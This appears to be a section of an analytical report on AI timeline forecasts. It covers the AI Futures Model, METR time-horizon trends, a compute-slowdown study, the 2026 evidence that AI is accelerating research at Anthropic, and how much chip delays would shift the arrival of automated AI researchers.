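The AI Futures Project published its AI Futures Model in December 2025. The model's first major milestone is the Automated Coder, an AI that could replace a leading company's entire coding staff. The next is the Superhuman AI Researcher, which could replace the researchers as well.

In the model, developers use compute both to train AI systems and to run experiments. Because experiments need compute, extra coding labour can speed up research only so much. The model uses a fixed forecast of the leading AI project's compute supply, so a chip delay doesn't affect the results unless someone changes that forecast.

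The closest thing to a published sensitivity test is a comparison of the new model with the project's earlier AI 2027 timelines model. With Eli Lifland's median settings, the new model puts the coding milestone about five years later, in December 2031 instead of January 2027. The project gave an approximate breakdown of this change.

| Change from the earlier model | Years later |
|---|---|
| Partly automated research speeds up progress less | 2 |
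| Updated parameters, mostly about the length of tasks AI can do | 1 |
| Slower projected growth in compute and staff | 1 |
| Experiments also need compute | 1 |

Chips account for only part of the third row, because it combines compute with staff, and compute growth also depends on spending. The model's assumptions about AI progress itself mattered more. Daniel Kokotajlo, another of its creators, found that the forecast for the Automated Coder moved from 2029 to 2034 when an ordinary exponential trend in the length of coding tasks AI can complete replaced an accelerating one.

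That trend comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. METR's "time horizon" is the length of software task an AI can complete with a given reliability, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) moved their forecasts earlier, mainly because time horizons were growing faster than they had thought. None of the four reasons they listed concerned chips. Kokotajlo's median forecast for the Automated Coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028.

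In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) added a method based on how much AI speeds up programmers. Kokotajlo estimated that the present speed-up was 2 times and guessed that 20 times would correspond to the Automated Coder. The part of the speed-up above 1 was doubling every five months. For it to grow from 1 to 19 takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, which gives a date in spring 2028. This simple version has no compute term, though the full model does.

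In the August update, Halstead also called the full model's compute and staffing inputs "somewhat rough" and noted that nobody had updated them since the previous December, although Halstead by then expected more spending on data centres. The model may therefore have understated compute growth.

The other weakness is that the model leaves out the automation of hardware research and chip production. Halstead thinks that with it included, AI would be quite unlikely to take more than five years to go from automating coding to beating top experts at virtually everything. Halstead therefore capped that period at two, five or ten years in most simulations. In December, Lifland had made a similar adjustment, which raised the chance of superintelligence following the Automated Coder within three years from 43% to 60%, but within one year only from 26% to 30%. New chips take a long time to design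 and manufacture, so automating that work would mostly shorten the slower scenarios.

### What a compute slowdown would do

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) estimates the largest delays. It estimates that AI would reach a one-month time horizon at 50% reliability in 2033, compared with 2029 if past trends continued. At 80% reliability, the delay is seven years.

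Their argument starts from two assumptions. An AI's time horizon depends only on its effective training compute, and software improves according to a standard economic model of research:

**Rate of change of A ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ**

Here *A* is the efficiency of the algorithms and *E* is the compute used for experiments. The exponent λ measures how much research speeds up with extra compute, and β measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find. Dividing both sides by *A* shows that software's growth rate is proportional to E^λ ÷ A^β. That rate can stay constant only if A^β grows as fast as E^λ, so in the long run software's growth rate is λ/β times that of experiment compute.

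Whitfill and colleagues also assume that training and experiments take constant shares of a developer's research compute. Combining these assumptions gives

**Time-horizon growth = γ × (1 + λ/β) × growth in research compute**

where γ is the percentage increase in time horizon from a 1% increase in effective compute. From 2019 to 2025, time horizons and compute both grew at roughly constant rates, which implies that γ was constant too. If it stays constant, halving compute growth halves time-horizon growth. The forecast then needs only the past ratio of the two growth rates and a projection of future compute.

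To test whether γ is constant, they compared models of different sizes within two families, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. Models in the same family share nearly the same algorithms, so differences in ability should come mostly from training compute. They estimated most of the time horizons from benchmark scores. A single slope across both families explained 91% of the variation that remained after allowing for each family's and benchmark's average. This rose to 95% when they corrected for the largest models having too little training data for their size. The slope was about 0.45, so ten times the compute gives a time horizon about 2.8 times as long.

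This is reasonable evidence about the relationship between training compute and ability over about four orders of magnitude, though the curve flattens slightly at the top. It doesn't test the more disputed assumption that compute alone determines how fast researchers improve algorithms. The equation has no term for human or AI labour. Whitfill and colleagues acknowledge that this rules out a "software-only singularity", in which better AI improves its own software fast enough for progress to keep accelerating without more compute.

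They also estimated the effect of adding human researchers. If OpenAI's staff kept growing 1.6-fold a year, halving compute growth would reduce time-horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%. This estimate assumes steady hiring, so it doesn't cover the possibility that AI suddenly makes the workforce several times as productive.

The compute projection uses OpenAI's spending forecasts to 2030, as reported in September 2025, and then continues the growth rate of the final forecast year. Compute stays near its past trend until about 2028, and then its growth slows. The projection assumes that FLOP per dollar keeps improving at its 2018–2025 rate, so the whole slowdown comes from spending. Slower chip progress would lengthen the resulting delays in AI progress.

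Harder milestones are delayed longer because more of the progress towards them happens after 2028. A one-week time horizon at 50% reliability arrives only two years late. Allowing for the flattening at the top of the curve raises that delay to seven years, because each further gain in ability then needs more compute than the last.

### How that forecast compares with 2026

Time horizons have grown faster than the study's trend of doubling every seven months. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put the doubling time at about 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. By April 2026, Kokotajlo and Lifland were using doubling times of 4 and 4.5 months.

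Compute growth explains little of this speedup. In the study's data, OpenAI's research compute and time horizons had grown at nearly the same rate, about 3.3-fold a year. If the two are proportional, research compute must grow six- to eightfold a year for time horizons to double every 4 to 4.5 months. OpenAI's total compute only quadrupled in 2024 and again in 2025, and will probably grow about 3.4-fold in 2026. Research may have received a larger share of that compute, but something besides the number of chips seems to have sped up progress.

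The 2026 results suggest that AI will pass more milestones before the predicted slowdown starts in about 2028, but it is too early to test the slowdown itself. If time horizons keep doubling every 4 to 4.5 months, AI would reach the one-month milestone around the start of 2028, instead of in 2029 as the old trend projected, and most of the four-year delay would disappear. OpenAI has also raised its planned compute spending since the study.

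The study's rule is still useful as a warning about later years. If a developer's compute grew only 1.6-fold a year, the rate in the central projection for the whole world in 2030, a seven-month doubling time would lengthen to about 18 months under the rule.

### The November 2026 update

In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) moved their forecasts much earlier. They now expect the Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. In August, Kokotajlo had the earliest forecast of the group, and he gave only a 50% chance of it arriving before 2029.

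The change was prompted mainly by METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), not by any new chip or data centre. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before and that AI assistance accounted for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. Lifland and colleagues inferred that AI was speeding up overall progress by a factor of 1.7. Their most aggressive forecast from August had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November.

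They then kept the existing model and its parameter distributions but selected only the simulations that matched the 1.7-fold speed-up. The median date for the Superhuman AI Researcher in those simulations was February 2027. The median was later when they also required a speed-up of only 1.2-fold in May 2026, because that implies slower growth than in most of the selected simulations. Simpler extrapolations gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028. Measured research speed therefore moved the forecast by well over a year without any change in the expected supply of chips.

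Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains that if training compute keeps growing at its old rate, software has to supply all of the acceleration, so doubling overall progress requires a much larger change in research. In the arrival formula, compute and software each contribute 0.5, so doubling the total from 1 to 2 means tripling software's contribution to 1.5. Cotra's estimate is similar, at 2.5 to 3 times.

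If labour and experiment compute matter equally for software progress, speeding up that progress by a given factor requires labour productivity to rise by the square of that factor. Allowing for uncertainty about AI's contribution, Cotra uses a software speed-up of 2 to 3 times, which requires researchers to work 4 to 9 times as fast. The required increase in researchers' speed may be nearer 10 times today, because faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner. Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about 12 times.

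The next table shows how this changes the effect of halving hardware progress, for the same thousandfold gap.

| | Arrival with normal chip progress | Delay if software is unaffected | Delay if software slows in proportion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal software progress | 3 years | 3 months | 6 months |
| Software progress tripled | 1.5 years | 3 weeks | 3 months |

Faster software makes chips less important in both columns, but much less so if researchers depend on experiment compute.

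### Does compute or software set the pace?

METR's estimate is uncertain. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the acceleration ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the 80% attribution to AI.

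Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* considers an unusually big increase in training compute as one explanation for the jump in ability with Anthropic's Mythos model. Mythos cost about five times as much to use as its predecessor, which suggested that it was much larger and had taken much more compute to train. Such an increase would have brought future gains forward without changing the long-run trend. But METR, which had access to Anthropic's internal data on training compute, was confident that faster growth in compute did not explain the acceleration. Its conclusion should carry more weight than an inference from prices.

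But training compute is only part of what researchers use. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a company whose researchers become more productive has a strong reason to give them more compute for experiments. Counting that extra compute reduces AI's share of the acceleration to below 50%. Tadepalli illustrates the argument with a formula from Greenblatt:

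**Software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45**

Tripling software progress would take 7.4 times as much labour if research compute stayed fixed, but only three times as much if compute also tripled. Halving research compute without changing labour would reduce software progress by 27%. So if Tadepalli is right, AI assistance increases researchers' demand for chips, and a shortage would slow software progress even if AI helped them work faster.

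nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (begun in 2024), offers a different explanation. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, OpenAI's rate of progress roughly doubled in 2024, when it introduced models trained to reason through large-scale reinforcement learning. Anthropic's rate doubled only in late 2025. Each company sped up once, so Anthropic may simply have made the same change later. In December 2025, Kokotajlo had thought that the gains from scaling up reinforcement learning would soon fade. By April 2026, however, new models were still following the faster trend.

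The same kind of dispute concerns OpenAI's pretraining. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) analysed how well 13 of OpenAI's models predict text from OpenAI's codebase. The error measure fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026) argues that this is what one would expect from a company that had failed to scale up pretraining for two years. On this account, once OpenAI solved the problem, it could apply two years of accumulated research and use chips it already had.

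If gw is right, a late chip might affect progress only after a long lag, because OpenAI in 2026 was still catching up with its earlier hardware. Its progress would depend more on new chips once it had caught up. This explanation fits the timing, but it concerns OpenAI and doesn't contradict METR's findings about Anthropic.

AI assistance probably explains a substantial part of the recent acceleration, but less than 80% if one counts the extra research compute separately. The assumption that software progress doesn't depend on compute therefore looks too strong, as does the assumption in Whitfill and colleagues' model that it depends only on compute. For a thousandfold gap, the two versions of the arrival formula give a reasonable range for the effect of slower chip progress.

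### When a late chip would change the date

If the Superhuman AI Researcher arrives in 2027, developers will build it mostly with Blackwell and Rubin chips. Feynman would come too late to make a difference. In the earlier example, a two-quarter delay to Rubin Ultra removes 3 to 5 million H100e from a world stock of 124 million at the end of 2027. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, that loss delays progress by four to seven days, or perhaps two weeks if software progress also slows.

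A single developer could lose much more time. If a company planned its next data centre around the delayed chip and couldn't get any substitute for six months, it would miss half a year of compute growth, or 0.25 orders of magnitude. That would set it back three months, or up to six if its software progress also stopped. Its competitors might not lose any time, so a different company might reach the milestone first, on nearly the same date.

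An industry-wide delay would push the arrival date back further. If every vendor's next generation came a year late and FLOP per dollar did not improve in the meantime, arrival would come two to four months later, assuming normal rates of software progress.

Hardware matters most if spending stops growing, because better chips are then the only source of growth in compute. The central projection comes close to this in 2030, when spending rises by only about 9%. With no growth in spending, a thousandfold gap takes 4.6 years to close if software keeps improving at its usual rate, and halving the rate of hardware progress adds seven months. If software progress scales with compute, the same gap takes 10 years, and halving the rate of hardware progress adds another 10. Chip roadmaps therefore matter much more to a forecaster who expects advanced AI in the 2030s than to one who expects it in 2027.

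Even if AI takes over AI research early, chips could determine how quickly it improves afterwards. In the December 2025 version of the AI Futures Model, with Lifland's settings, each doubling of research speed came faster than the last in 38% of simulations when only the AI's research judgement improved. In the median case, each doubling took 20% longer than the one before, so progress would gradually slow unless developers kept adding compute. A delay to Feynman could therefore postpone superintelligence even if it didn't affect when AI took over the research.
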